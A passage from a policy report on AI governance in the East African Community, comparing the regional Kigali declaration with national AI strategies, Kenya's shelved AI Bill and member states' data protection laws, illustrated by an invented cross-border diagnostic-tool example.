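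EAC Germany presents the European Union's AI Act as a benchmark that the region could adapt to its own circumstances. The Act bans a few uses, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and puts strict duties on others, such as software that screens job applicants. Borrowing this list would save time, but enforcing it would be harder, since CIPIT found that regulators in East Africa have limited technical capacity. CIPIT also points out that the states' existing constitutions and data protection laws already apply to AI.

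The conveners of the strategy's validation workshop named bias, privacy, job displacement and digital inequality as risks, according to Okitela. The declaration is much vaguer about specific harms. It does not mention job losses or use the words "bias", "privacy" or "misuse". Its references to ethics and inclusion could cover some of these risks, but a regulator could not do much with them.

The resolution on local data (9) is probably the most relevant to bias. An X-ray program trained mostly on European patients may make more mistakes in Kampala, and local training data could help to correct that. Local data can be biased too, for example if it comes mainly from city hospitals. The solution would be to test the program on the groups who will use it, but the declaration does not require this.

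Privacy matters more if the plan succeeds, because the plan depends on moving more data between more organisations and countries. The ministers want data governance to be "secure", but security does not guarantee privacy. A ministry could protect its health records from hackers and still use them in ways patients never agreed to.

Both texts address jobs mainly through training. Training helps clerks whose work changes and graduates who cannot find a first job because they lack the digital skills employers want. It does less for workers in occupations that shrink faster than new jobs appear, and they may need income support or help to move. The workshop's conveners recognised job displacement as a risk, but no public account of the strategy includes a measure for people who lose work to AI.

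Fortunate Muyambi of EASTECO told Okitela that the strategy would offer guidelines to avoid the misuse of AI, but he gave no examples of misuse. Guidelines for governments and firms would have little effect on criminals who clone a relative's voice to ask for money unless police can investigate. If governments used AI to monitor their critics, the guidelines would depend on the restraint of the same governments that approved them. The Digital Leaders Forum also raised misinformation, which the declaration does not mention.

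### General-purpose models

Neither the declaration nor the public accounts of the strategy deal specifically with advanced general-purpose models, the large systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The declaration would integrate ethical principles "across all AI systems", which includes these models but doesn't single them out. It doesn't cover testing them before release, what their developers should tell governments, or what happens when one causes serious harm.

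This omission is significant because East Africans already use these models. Audace Niyonkuru, founder of the language technology company Digital Umuganda, said in Kigali that people increasingly rely on all three assistants to interpret between languages. He added that most assistants learn mainly from non-African data and fit African contexts poorly. Equity Group, a large East African banking group, told the same conference that it requires all its staff to train in generative AI.

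General-purpose models are also hard to regulate by risk. A nurse might use the same assistant to draft a letter, which is low-risk, and to interpret for a patient describing symptoms, which may not be. If the law regulates only the use, most of the duties fall on the hospital, which has no way to inspect the model. The EU's Act partly addresses this by placing separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, with stricter duties for the most powerful models. If the EAC takes the Act as its benchmark, it will have to decide whether to copy these duties too.

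The EAC could not easily enforce such duties alone. Its economy is small, and a foreign developer might withdraw a product rather than change it. More realistically, the EAC could set conditions when governments buy AI services, or use the results of tests done elsewhere and add checks in Kiswahili and other local languages. The resolutions on procurement, standards and partnerships allow all of this but do not require it.

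### Musenero's five proposals

The ministerial session that issued the declaration opened with a keynote by Monica Musenero Masanza, Uganda's minister of science, technology and innovation. She argued that using AI was not enough, because if East Africans only bought AI services, most of the income would go to the foreign companies that owned them. According to Sibomana and colleagues, she blamed fragmented national policies, too little computing infrastructure, poor data sharing and weak consumer protection.

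Her first proposal was a regional governance structure, such as an EAC AI Council, along with harmonised policies that would create a single digital market. The declaration includes policy harmonisation, but not the Council or a promise of a single digital market. Ministers instead chose the Digital Leaders Forum to align national efforts and assigned AI policy co-ordination to the planned Centre of Excellence. A Council of ministers or regulators might have had more authority than a forum with many kinds of members, but the record of her speech does not include the powers she had in mind.

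Three of her other proposals appear fairly directly in the declaration. She wanted investment in "sovereign" cloud and computing infrastructure, which corresponds to the resolutions on shared infrastructure and local cloud systems. Her framework for exchanging data across borders became the broader commitment to harmonised data governance. She also wanted support for local innovators and locally developed models, which several resolutions cover.

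The last proposal was a "Made-in-EAC" brand for AI products, which the region would promote through trade partnerships. The declaration does not include it. The closest resolutions cover partnerships and support for local products at home, but not exports. A brand would also have needed a standard, because buyers abroad would want to know what the label guaranteed.

The overlap suggests that Musenero's views on ownership were close to what other governments would accept. Adolf Mkenda, Tanzania's education and science minister, agreed with her recommendations and said that East Africans should produce AI knowledge as well as use it. The overlap does not prove that she shaped the text, since officials had probably drafted most of it before she spoke, and much of it reflects two days of conference discussion.

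Consumer protection received less attention. Musenero named it as one of the region's four main problems, but none of her five proposals dealt with it directly, and it does not appear in the declaration. The ethics resolution comes closest to addressing it.

Musenero compared the task with the Standard Gauge Railway and the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, two very large regional projects, and asked leaders for similar ambition. Unlike the AI plans, a railway has a route, a contractor and a price, so people can see when it is late.

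### Kaitesi's warning and what has followed

In her closing remarks, Usta Kaitesi, Rwanda's minister of state for foreign affairs, called the declaration a significant milestone but warned that such texts must be more than symbolic. She said people should judge it by its tangible results. Beatrice Askul, Kenya's minister for EAC affairs, had made a similar appeal for implementation earlier in the session. These were fair demands, but the text the ministers had just approved lacked the baselines or targets needed to measure results.

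According to Sibomana and colleagues, the conference's organisers, EASTECO and IUCEA, were mainly responsible for taking up its resolutions and reporting on them at the next conference, due in Tanzania in March 2028. If they also report on the declaration there, its first regular progress report will come almost two years after ministers issued it.

The last such report, given to ministers in Kigali, covered the 30 resolutions from the previous conference, held in Nairobi in 2024. According to the published summary, implementation was progressing "at varying capacities". The summary lists five kinds of activity, including scholarships and a student exchange programme, but does not show how many resolutions the states had completed or which states had fallen behind.

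EAC ministers have been much more specific about university fees. An existing Council directive requires universities to charge students from other Partner States on the same terms as local students and to accept the fees in local currency. The rule is precise enough that ministers meeting in October 2026 could tell that some universities were not fully following it. They recommended a regional assessment and assigned it to IUCEA and the national higher education regulators, with findings due at the 23rd meeting of their Sectoral Council, The Observer reported.

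## How do the eight states' own AI policies differ?

Kenya and Rwanda have national AI plans, while Tanzania and Uganda are still drafting theirs. None of these four is known to have passed a law specifically on AI, although a Kenyan senator proposed one in 2026. The position in Burundi, DR Congo, Somalia and South Sudan is much less clear.

The main comparison is CIPIT's mid-2026 review of Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda. Its researchers concluded that the region "is not converging around a single pathway". Kenya started with a strategy and is now writing a policy. Rwanda started with a policy and an office to monitor it, Tanzania with guidance for hospitals and schools, and Uganda with a plan for its data. The researchers worked from public documents and did not rank the countries, so their review is better evidence of what governments have approved than of what they have done.

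These differences affect the regional plan because the first resolution of the Kigali declaration supports national AI policies that match the EAC strategy. EASTECO and the Secretariat will have to apply that resolution to governments that are at different stages and have different bodies in charge of AI policy.

### Kenya

Kenya's government launched its National AI Strategy 2025–2030 on 27 March 2025, aiming to make the country Africa's leading hub for developing AI models. The plan covers digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation, and its priorities include agriculture, health, education, finance and public services. It also provides for phased delivery and monitoring against defined indicators, according to CIPIT, while the Kigali declaration provides for neither.

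Kenya's government planned to start with a "soft" regulatory framework, review existing laws on employment, intellectual property and cybercrime, and develop AI legislation as adoption grew, according to EY's *Kenya releases the National AI Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). It also aimed to harmonise digital, tax and cybersecurity laws across East and Central Africa, a year before the Kigali declaration.

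Some of Kenya's soft regulation already exists. Its standards bureau released a draft code of practice for AI in 2024, and its Media Council has written guides for journalists. The communications regulator runs a sandbox, where firms test AI products under supervision.

Kenya's ministry for information and the digital economy leads work on the national AI strategy and chairs a steering committee under it. In June 2026 the Cabinet added a Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence to co-ordinate AI policy across government, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Govt Unveils AI Committee to Steer National Strategy* (2026). A Cabinet committee should be better able to settle disputes between ministries.

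In July the ministry published a draft Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy. The strategy lists what Kenya wants to achieve by 2030, while the policy would set out the principles and bodies that govern AI. Under the draft, a National AI and Emerging Technologies Council would co-ordinate the work, and ministries, county governments, universities and companies would carry it out.

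William Kabogo, the minister responsible, urged Kenyans to help shape Kenya's draft AI policy, allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reported on 28 July. The consultation closed a week later, on 4 August, according to *Kenya AI Policy Draft Released for Public Consultation* (Ngugi, 2026).

#### The Artificial Intelligence Bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 would have introduced binding rules much sooner. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) describes its main provisions. An AI Commissioner would have had powers to register and audit AI systems, investigate complaints and enforce the rules. A separate AI Authority would have set standards and run sandboxes, and a committee would have advised the government on new risks.

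The Bill proposed fines of up to 5 million Kenyan shillings (roughly $39,000) or a percentage of annual turnover. It also proposed criminal offences with prison terms of up to two years. One offence covered harmful deepfakes, which are AI-made images, video or audio that imitate real people.

The Senate's ICT committee rejected the Bill in October. Its members thought that fines, criminal liability and continuing compliance duties would together push local developers out of a young market. The worry is reasonable, because Kenyan AI firms are mostly startups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health, lending and education. They have thin margins and no legal departments, so a fine that a multinational could easily absorb could close a firm with five employees.

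By December, a Senate committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed with the Bill and that AI legislation wait for a national policy, according to *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026). This suggests that the July draft was still unfinished. The committee only made a recommendation, so the Bill has not been formally dropped.

One practical reason to finish the policy first is that the Bill would have created three bodies while the ministry was designing a fourth, the Council. If parliament had acted first, the ministry would have had to fit its policy around a Commissioner it had not planned for, or ask parliament to amend a new law. CIPIT also pointed out that the national strategy had only just entered implementation when the Bill appeared, so nobody could yet see what gaps it would leave.

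AI systems can harm people while the ministry is still drafting. Kenya's data protection law gives some protection against automated decisions, but Ngugi argued that a gap remained. In September, the Kenyan MP John Kiarie sought tougher safeguards amid discussion of whether existing laws were adequate, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kiarie seeks tougher safeguards as AI takes root in Kenya* (2026).

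There are strong reasons to delay the new institutions but weaker ones to delay the offences, because Parliament could punish someone who makes a harmful deepfake without first deciding which council co-ordinates AI policy. A Bill limited to such harms would have avoided most of the committee's objections. Waiting is also easier to defend if the ministry commits to a date for the policy, but there is no public sign that it has.

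### Rwanda

Rwanda's National AI Policy has milestones from 2023 to 2028. It contains 14 recommendations in six priority areas: computing and storage, AI specialists, the wider workforce, data, use of AI by government and business, and responsible use. The implementation plan names the institution responsible for each part. Rwanda is as ambitious as Kenya, hoping to become the most advanced AI-powered society in Africa and to export its expertise.

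Rwanda's policy assigns a Responsible AI Office to monitor and evaluate progress. According to CIPIT, none of the other three countries has a comparable office. Its duties also include integrating the policy into regional-level policies, so EASTECO has an obvious counterpart in Kigali. The published duties do not include licensing AI products or fining companies, which makes the office different from the Commissioner in Kenya's Bill.

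Rwanda also has a readiness and maturity framework, a set of indicators for measuring progress in the six areas. Participants at the Digital Leaders Forum wanted this kind of tool for the regional strategy. However, CIPIT found no published results comparing one assessment with the next, so outsiders cannot yet use the framework to check whether Rwanda is making progress.

The Rwanda AI Scaling Hub, announced in April 2025, is more concrete. The ICT ministry set it up through an agreement with the Gates Foundation to use AI in health care, farming and education, including in rural and underserved areas. A hub like this addresses a common problem, where a tool works in a trial but no ministry has the money or staff to introduce it nationally. The agreement also ties part of Rwanda's AI work to an outside funder, whose priorities may differ from the EAC's.

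Rwanda has no AI law. Its constitution and its laws on personal data and ICT still apply to companies and public bodies that use AI.

### Tanzania

Tanzania's government began with guidelines because it considered AI use to be at an early stage and wanted to consult the public before proposing a national policy. The ICT ministry is guiding work on a national AI strategy, which CIPIT described in mid-2026 as a draft under discussion.

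Tanzania's government presents AI largely as a question of sovereignty, which it divides into control over technology, control over data, and "values sovereignty". The last presumably means that AI should suit Tanzanian values and culture. This focus on sovereignty broadly fits the Kigali declaration, which includes a resolution on African ownership. But it could make regional projects harder if Tanzania understands sovereignty as national control and its neighbours want to share equipment and records.

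Before completing the strategy, Tanzania carried out a readiness assessment with UNESCO's support. In such an assessment, officials and outside experts examine a country's laws, institutions, skills, data and infrastructure. Tanzania scored better on infrastructure and data than on technical skills and institutional capacity. This suggests that the country needs trained people and clear responsibilities more urgently than further ideas for using AI.

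Guidance already exists for health and education. The health ministry's 2022 policy framework covers the use of AI in health services and data management. The education guidelines, from January 2025, apply to schools, vocational colleges and universities. They require every institution to write its own AI framework covering privacy, security, ethics and student wellbeing, and to review it periodically.

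Tanzania's guidelines on AI in education leave a good deal to head teachers. A well-staffed university can write a careful framework, but a rural secondary school may copy one or ignore the requirement. This also complicates regional alignment, because rules could vary between institutions within Tanzania as well as between Tanzania and Uganda. Some schools may find the guidelines hard to follow because they were no longer on the education ministry's website when CIPIT published its review.

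Farmers and companies are already using AI ahead of the national strategy. One Tanzanian tool that detects crop disease from images had reportedly reached about 63,000 farmers by August 2025. Banks and mobile-money companies use AI to detect fraud and score customers for credit. CIPIT expects this experience to shape the questions the strategy will have to answer, such as who is accountable when an automated decision is wrong.

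### Uganda

Uganda's Cabinet originally asked for a national AI policy. Officials then decided that AI was too closely linked to other new technologies to treat alone, according to the Ministry of ICT and National Guidance's *Ministry Engages Stakeholders on Uganda’s National Emerging Technologies Strategy*. They broadened the work to include blockchain, cloud computing, big data and quantum computing, with AI as the "flagship". An eleven-member National AI Task Force from government, universities and technical institutions guides the drafting.

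The wider scope has probably delayed the work. In April 2026 the ministry expected to finish by June. On 1 October the government planned to launch a national AI strategy before the end of the year, as Nalubwama (2026) reported in *Govt to launch National AI Strategy this year*. There was no report of a launch by early December.

Uganda also carried out a UNESCO readiness assessment in 2026, while drafting its strategy. CIPIT dates the validation meeting to May, while Katusiime (2026), in *AI@70*, dates it to June. Either way, the findings came just as the ministry had hoped to finish the strategy, which may be another reason for the delay.

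A second strategy is under way. The communications regulator has its own AI task force working separately from the ministry, according to the Kampala law firm Kirunda & Co in Chambers and Partners' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). The firm also reported that the ministry had not decided whether to propose an AI Act or leave regulation to each sector. The government's science and innovation secretariat had recommended a law, and officials had expected a decision by the end of 2025.

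Uganda already follows the sector-led approach in practice. Julian Rweju, a director at the National Information Technology Authority, said at a national ID expo that technology changes so quickly that a policy can be obsolete by the time the government approves it, Nalubwama reported. Her agency therefore encourages sectors to write their own rules, and the Bank of Uganda has done so for AI in finance. A central bank understands lending much better than a general AI office would. The disadvantage is that patients and borrowers could have very different rights when a program makes a mistake about them.

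Rweju also said that the government links its online services to the national ID and uses AI to find patterns in what each person looks up. Someone who often searches for farming information would see services suited to farmers. That could be helpful, but the same records would let officials see who had been reading about HIV treatment or how to complain about the police. Uganda's data protection law covers such records, but the country still has no AI policy that specifies which kinds of profiling the government should avoid.

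#### The National Data Strategy and the dispute over it

Uganda finished its data plan first. On 20 October 2026 the ICT ministry launched a five-year National Data Strategy with a budget of 1.6 trillion Ugandan shillings (very roughly $450 million), as Masaba (2026) reported in *Uganda launches National Data Strategy*. The government would provide three quarters of the money. It hopes to raise about a fifth by selling data services, which looks uncertain, and the rest from donors and companies. The finance ministry will chair the steering committee, which is an advantage over the Kigali declaration, which no finance minister signed.

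The strategy addresses the problem that public bodies hold data in separate systems without common standards, so a ministry cannot easily combine farm records with information on roads and markets. Nwanne Vwede-Obahor of the UN Development Programme said at the launch that only 36% of the indicators in Uganda's national development plan had data. EASTECO will have trouble obtaining reliable baselines for a regional plan if Uganda cannot measure most of its own.

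The Uganda Bureau of Statistics objected the next day. Its director, Chris Mukiza, called the strategy "illegal, irregular, redundant", arguing that the law already makes the bureau responsible for co-ordinating national statistics, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). He may be claiming too much, since data governance covers far more than official statistics, including hospital records and land registries, which are mainly used to run services. Still, the dispute could slow the work, and it leaves the EAC with two Ugandan bodies that each claim authority over part of the country's public data.

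### Burundi, DR Congo, Somalia and South Sudan

CIPIT selected its four countries partly because they had enough policy documents to compare. That suggests documents from the other four are scarcer or harder to obtain, but those governments may still have AI policies. CIPIT warned that governments may keep AI plans in draft or include them in broader digital policies, where researchers can easily miss them.

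Burundi, DR Congo, Somalia and South Sudan make up half of the EAC's membership, and DR Congo alone has roughly a third of the bloc's people. Findings about Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda therefore should not be generalized to the whole region. The first four states have taken some part in the regional process, but that does not show what their governments are doing at home.

EASTECO could fill this gap with fairly little effort by asking each government to name its main AI document, the document's status, the lead body, and any Bill before parliament. The answers would also give it a baseline for judging the strategy's effect on these states.

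### Can the EAC strategy guide the states that are still drafting?

Tanzania and Uganda have the most freedom to follow the regional strategy because they have not settled their own. If the regional strategy contained a common list of high-risk uses, for instance, Tanzania could copy it into its national text with almost no extra work, and Kenya could add it to its unfinished policy. States with less money and fewer specialists would save the most by starting from a regional model instead of paying for a long drafting process.

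Education and science ministers adopted the EAC strategy at the end of October, only two months before the date by which Uganda had promised its own. That left enough time to add a reference to the regional text, but probably not to redesign a national plan around it. Ugandan officials may have worked from earlier drafts of the EAC strategy, since Kampala hosted both the validation workshop and the ministers' meeting.

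Some member states look outside the EAC for guidance on AI. In March 2026, shortly before the Kigali conference, Uganda's Ministry of ICT and National Guidance said it would follow the recommendations of UNESCO and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Tanzania based its readiness assessment on UNESCO's method and principles. The two countries may therefore end up with similar policies because both used UNESCO's work, which would make it hard to credit the EAC strategy for the similarity.

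Shared experts may also spread ideas between states. Uganda's consultant, Timothy Waema, is a professor at the University of Nairobi, and EASTECO looked within the region for consultants to draft the EAC strategy. Because a fairly small number of specialists advise several governments, the policies could partly align without instruction from ministers.

Regional guidance may also fail to reach the people who write the detailed rules. Suppose a firm sells credit-scoring software in Kampala and Dar es Salaam. In Uganda, the Bank of Uganda's AI rules matter most to the firm, while Tanzania's existing AI guidance covers health and education. An agreement between the two ICT ministries would change little for the firm unless the central banks took part. Agreements on AI in health and education would likewise need the health regulators and exam boards. The EAC would have to involve these bodies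 early, because each new set of sector rules makes a common approach harder to introduce.

### Will Kenya and Rwanda change what they have?

Kenya and Rwanda have already chosen their priorities and set up bodies to pursue them. Changing these plans would take officials time and might unsettle funders, and the Kigali declaration contains no penalty for leaving a national plan unchanged. National pride may also hinder cooperation. Kenya wants to be Africa's leading AI hub and Rwanda its most advanced AI-powered society, while a Ugandan strategy from 2020 sets a goal of a leading African position in new technologies by 2040. Governments with these ambitions will not readily agree that a shared centre or computer should go to a neighbour.

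Kenya's and Rwanda's AI policies can still change. Kenya's policy is a draft, and the country may later pass a law. Its strategy, which ends in 2030, already commits it to work on common rules with its neighbours. Rwanda's milestones end in 2028, so its government will probably need a new plan about halfway through the EAC strategy. Both governments could keep their current documents and align the next ones, which would be much easier politically than reopening an approved text.

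They may not need to change much, since both already support investment in computing, data and skills, as the declaration does. It would be harder to agree on specific rules, such as which uses of AI require testing and whether one country accepts another's approval. None of the four countries has settled those questions in an AI law. If the Senate confirms the failure of Kenya's Bill, the states would have more time to agree on common rules before national laws set them. Had the Bill passed, a Kenyan Commissioner would have begun setting requirements that the other states would have had to copy or work around.

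The national plans could also shape the regional strategy. Kenyan and Rwandan officials arrive at EAC meetings with approved documents and working committees, and it is easier to propose wording from an existing policy than to draft it during a meeting. The strategy may therefore already fit Kenya and Rwanda quite well, while states with less in place may have to do more to follow it.

### The national policies compared

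The entries for Rwanda and Tanzania reflect CIPIT's review of mid-2026, and those for Kenya and Uganda run to early December.

| Partner State | Main instrument | Status | Lead body | AI Bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | National AI Strategy 2025–2030; AI and emerging technologies policy | Strategy launched in March 2025; policy published as a draft in July 2026 | Ministry for information and the digital economy; Standing Cabinet Committee on AI | Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026; a Senate committee recommends not proceeding |
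| Rwanda | National AI Policy, with milestones for 2023–2028 | In place | Ministry of ICT and Innovation; Responsible AI Office | None identified by CIPIT |
| Tanzania | National AI strategy; AI guidance for health and education | Strategy in draft; guidance issued | ICT ministry for the strategy; health and education ministries for the guidance | None identified by CIPIT |
| Uganda | National AI and emerging technologies strategy | In preparation; launch promised by the end of 2026 | Ministry of ICT and National Guidance; National AI Task Force | None reported; ministry undecided in May 2026 on whether to propose an Act |
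| Burundi | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| DR Congo | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Somalia | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| South Sudan | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

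## Which laws protect people's data, and could it cross borders under common rules?

None of the eight Partner States is known to have an AI-specific law, so most of the binding protection against harmful AI comes from data protection law, which governs how organisations collect, use and share information about identifiable people. Six of the states had such a law by 2025, according to CIPIT, but each state sets its own conditions for sending data abroad. Experts validated a common framework for cross-border data in mid-2026, but there is no report that ministers have endorsed it.

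### Why data law does most of the work

An AI system that scores borrowers, ranks job applicants or reads medical scans uses personal data, so data protection laws apply to it even if they never mention AI. In Uganda, legal duties depend on what a system does, not on whether it counts as AI, according to Chambers and Partners. CIPIT notes that consumer law and sector rules can also apply. For an individual, data protection law is usually more practical because a regulator can investigate a complaint without a lawsuit.

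Under Kenya's 2019 *Data Protection Act*, the Data Commissioner has 90 days to investigate and conclude a complaint (section 56). The Commissioner can order an organisation to change its practices (section 58), and anyone who suffers damage, including distress, is entitled to compensation (section 65).

The fines are weak, though. The maximum is 5 million shillings or, for a company, 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower (section 63). A large bank could treat 5 million shillings as a minor expense, while a startup with a turnover of 10 million shillings would risk a fine of at most 100,000 shillings (under $800).

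Data protection law also does not cover some harms. For example, a program that gives farmers bad planting advice may use no personal data. According to Chambers and Partners, organisations in Uganda must disclose why they process data but not that they use AI to do it, and no specific rules cover scraping websites for training data. Section 51 of Kenya's Act exempts processing that is necessary for national security or the public interest from much of the law, so people have the least protection when the state uses AI to watch them.

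### The laws state by state

Section 35 of Kenya's Act gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or significantly affects them. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or based on consent. An organisation that makes such a decision must tell the person in writing, and the person can ask it to reconsider or to decide again with a human involved.

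Regulation 22 of Kenya's *Data Protection (General) Regulations* adds duties to explain the logic behind automated decisions, prevent errors and remove discriminatory effects. But it defines an automated decision as one made "without any human involvement", so a lender might try to escape these duties by having an employee click "approve" after every score. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's highest court applied the EU's restrictions on automated decisions to automated credit scoring. Chambers and Partners thinks Ugandan courts may reason similarly.

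Rwanda, Tanzania and Uganda give people comparable rights over decisions made by software. In Uganda and Tanzania, a person uses the right by writing to the organisation concerned, which few people will do if they don't know that software made the decision.

All four countries have a regulator. Chambers and Partners reports that Uganda's has claimed authority over foreign AI companies that process Ugandans' data. This is a bold position, given the limited technical capacity of the region's regulators.

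The other four states are harder to assess. CIPIT counts Burundi and Somalia among the six with data protection laws, but it does not name a Burundian statute. It found no comprehensive framework in South Sudan or DR Congo. DR Congo's 2023 Digital Code contains rules on personal data, so the country has more data protection law than South Sudan, though it is unconfirmed whether it has a working regulator.

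| Partner State | Main law | Regulator | Decisions made by machine | Sending data abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Data Protection Act, 2019 | Office of the Data Protection Commissioner | Right to avoid or challenge solely automated decisions, with exceptions (section 35) | Safeguards or necessity (section 48); both consent and safeguards for sensitive data (section 49) |
| Rwanda | Law No. 058/2021 | National Cyber Security Authority | Similar right (Article 21) | Authorisation, consent or necessity (Article 48); storage abroad needs a certificate (Article 50) |
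| Tanzania | Personal Data Protection Act, 2022 | Personal Data Protection Commission | Similar right, on written notice (section 36) | Depends mainly on protection in the destination (sections 31 and 32) |
| Uganda | Data Protection and Privacy Act, 2019 (now Cap. 97) | Personal Data Protection Office | Similar right, on written notice (section 27) | Equivalent protection abroad, or consent (section 19) |
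| Somalia | Data Protection Act | Data Protection Authority | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Burundi | A law exists, according to CIPIT | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| DR Congo | Data provisions in the Digital Code, 2023 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| South Sudan | No comprehensive law | None for data protection | No general right in statute | No general conditions |

The section numbers for Tanzania and Uganda are those of the Acts as first passed.

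Kenya's rule on sensitive data is one of the biggest obstacles to regional sharing. The Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Cross Border Data Transfer* (2026) includes marital status and property details in this category, along with health, ethnic origin and biometric data. A Kenyan bank could therefore need its customers' consent to send loan files to a processing centre in Kampala, because many of the files would describe houses and land.

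Under regulation 26, Kenya also requires organisations that run elections, civil registration, public finance systems, basic education, or primary and secondary health care to either process the related personal data within Kenya or store at least one copy there.

### An invented example: a diagnostic tool in four countries

Suppose a company in Nairobi trains a program to find signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using the records of 200,000 Kenyan patients. It hosts the program on servers in Kigali, Rwanda. Clinics in Mbarara, Uganda, and Juba, South Sudan, send their patients' X-rays to the program and get results within a minute.

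#### Training on Kenyan records

In Kenya, only a health care provider, someone working under its responsibility, or a person bound by professional secrecy may process health data (section 46). The company would therefore need to work under a hospital or accept a legal duty of confidentiality. It would also have to assess the risks to patients and submit the assessment 60 days before it starts processing the data (section 31). It would need a parent's or guardian's consent to process children's records (section 33).

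The patients had their X-rays taken for treatment, but the company wants to use them to build a product. Further use of data has to fit the purpose of collection (section 30), and commercial use requires express consent or authority in a written law (section 37). The company might claim the exemption for data processed only for research, as long as the results identify nobody (section 53). A university study could qualify, but a company that plans to sell the tool would probably have trouble showing that it processed the data only for research.

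Kenya's Digital Health Act of 2023 also applies. According to Clyde & Co's *Health data protection in Kenya* (2026), regulators now expect health insurers to show documented procedures and board-level responsibility under both Acts. A company handling hospital records should probably expect similar scrutiny.

The company's simplest option is to make the records anonymous, because the Data Protection Act covers only data about people who can be identified. Even without names, a person's age, village and rare illness may together identify them.

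#### Hosting in Rwanda

If identifiable records go to Kigali, the company must obtain each patient's consent and confirm that appropriate safeguards are in place (section 49). It would have to trace 200,000 people, some of whom have moved or died. The rules are less strict inside Kenya, where a provider may be able to rely on one of the alternatives to consent in the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner's *Guidance Note on Processing of Health Data* (2024), such as a legal obligation or the public interest.

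The company must give the Data Commissioner proof of the safeguards, and the Commissioner can block the transfer. Rwanda has ratified the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data. Kenyan rules treat ratification as a sign of appropriate safeguards, but it does not make approval automatic, according to the Commissioner's 2026 guidance. Under the same guidance, the contract with the Rwandan host should name the destination countries and let the company inspect the host's systems, and the host may not pass the records on to improve its own products.

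Once the records reach Kigali, Rwandan law applies too. The company could avoid much of this by training the program in Nairobi and sending only the finished model. But AI models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, and neither Kenya's Act nor the Commissioner's guidance specifies when a trained model counts as personal data.

#### Use in Uganda

When the Mbarara clinic uploads an X-ray, it sends health data out of Uganda, so it must either get the patient's consent or be satisfied that Rwanda's protection is at least equivalent to Uganda's (section 19). Rwanda's law probably meets that standard, but a small clinic would find this hard to judge, so it would most likely ask each patient to sign a consent form. Read literally, Rwanda's Article 48 also covers sending the result back, so the host needs consent, authorisation or another legal ground. If engineers in Nairobi can open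 the X-rays to fix a fault, Kenyan law also applies.

A Ugandan patient can insist that a significant decision not rest solely on software. This right will seldom matter in medical care, because a doctor will normally see the software's result. Even if a tired doctor accepts every result, the decision still counts as the doctor's, though the patient may be no safer than if the software had decided alone.

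Uganda has no dedicated safety regime for AI products, according to Chambers and Partners, so no Ugandan regulator has to approve the tool as an AI product. A patient harmed by a missed diagnosis could sue under general law. The hardest part would be proving whether the model, a blurred X-ray or the doctor caused the harm.

#### Use in South Sudan

South Sudan has no comprehensive data law that would require the clinic in Juba to ask the patient before sending the X-ray abroad, and no data regulator to hear a complaint. The constitution protects privacy, but the patient would have to go to court and rely on that general principle. Rwandan law would still govern the host's work in Kigali, so the patient might be able to complain to the Rwandan authority if they knew which country held the image.

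The Juba hospital might also want some of the Kenyan records to check how the tool works. Kenya's Commissioner allows a recipient to pass data onward only if the next country offers essentially equivalent protection, which South Sudan would struggle to show. The hospital could therefore use the tool but not examine the identifiable records behind it.

None of the four countries' data laws provides for a joint investigation if the tool fails in several countries at once. The regulators could co-operate informally, but the Commissioner's guidance describes such co-operation as often slow or limited.

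### Should the data move at all?

Supporters of free data flows argue that the region needs larger datasets and a single market. Pooling records from several countries would make a tuberculosis program more reliable in places like Juba, and would help even more with rare diseases. Musenero took a similar view in Kigali when proposing a cross-border data framework.

A common framework would let banks, mobile-money operators, hospitals and universities exchange data and could reduce what firms spend on complying with different laws, according to The Citizen's *East Africa moves closer to single digital market*. In *Digital public infrastructure in the East African Community*, Musoni, Pouyé and Odhiambo (2026) name health as one field where connected systems could make integration more tangible. Their examples include a regional disease surveillance network and health records that patients could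 take across borders. Both depend on sending health data to another country, sometimes quickly.

In 2026 guidance, Kenya's Data Commissioner warns that attackers may intercept data sent abroad, recipients may use it for other purposes, and the destination may have weaker laws. People in Kenya may not know which country holds their data, and their own regulator cannot easily act there.

Tanzania's emphasis on sovereignty and the Kigali declaration's resolution on African ownership also favour keeping data at home. Rwanda would gain from hosting other countries' data, yet it requires organisations to obtain a certificate before storing personal data abroad. *EAC prioritises cybersecurity in digital push* (Mheta, 2026) reports that data protection and cybersecurity were identified as priorities in the regional parliament's budget debate in June 2026, where Fatma Ndangiza, a member from Rwanda,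 argued that digital transformation was not enough on its own.

Local control is a better argument than security for storing data within a country. A regulator can inspect a building in its own country, and a court can order the building's owner to hand over records. The security argument is weaker because a badly run server in Nairobi is no safer than a well-run one in Kigali. Kenya's rules also conflict, since regulation 26 can require an extra copy of health data in Kenya, while regulation 33 requires organisations to avoid making more copies than necessary.

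Musoni and colleagues favour regional data centres as a cost-effective way to support data sovereignty. This is a reasonable compromise for governments that mainly worry about dependence on American or Chinese companies. Regional centres are less useful to a government that distrusts its neighbours, and they would still require rules on which country's police could demand the data.

For some AI projects, the states could avoid moving records by using federated learning. Each hospital trains the model on its own computers and shares only the resulting adjustments to the model, which a central computer combines. The adjustments can still reveal something about patients, and every hospital needs adequate equipment and staff, but the method avoids the hardest consent problem in the example above.

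### Earlier attempts at common rules

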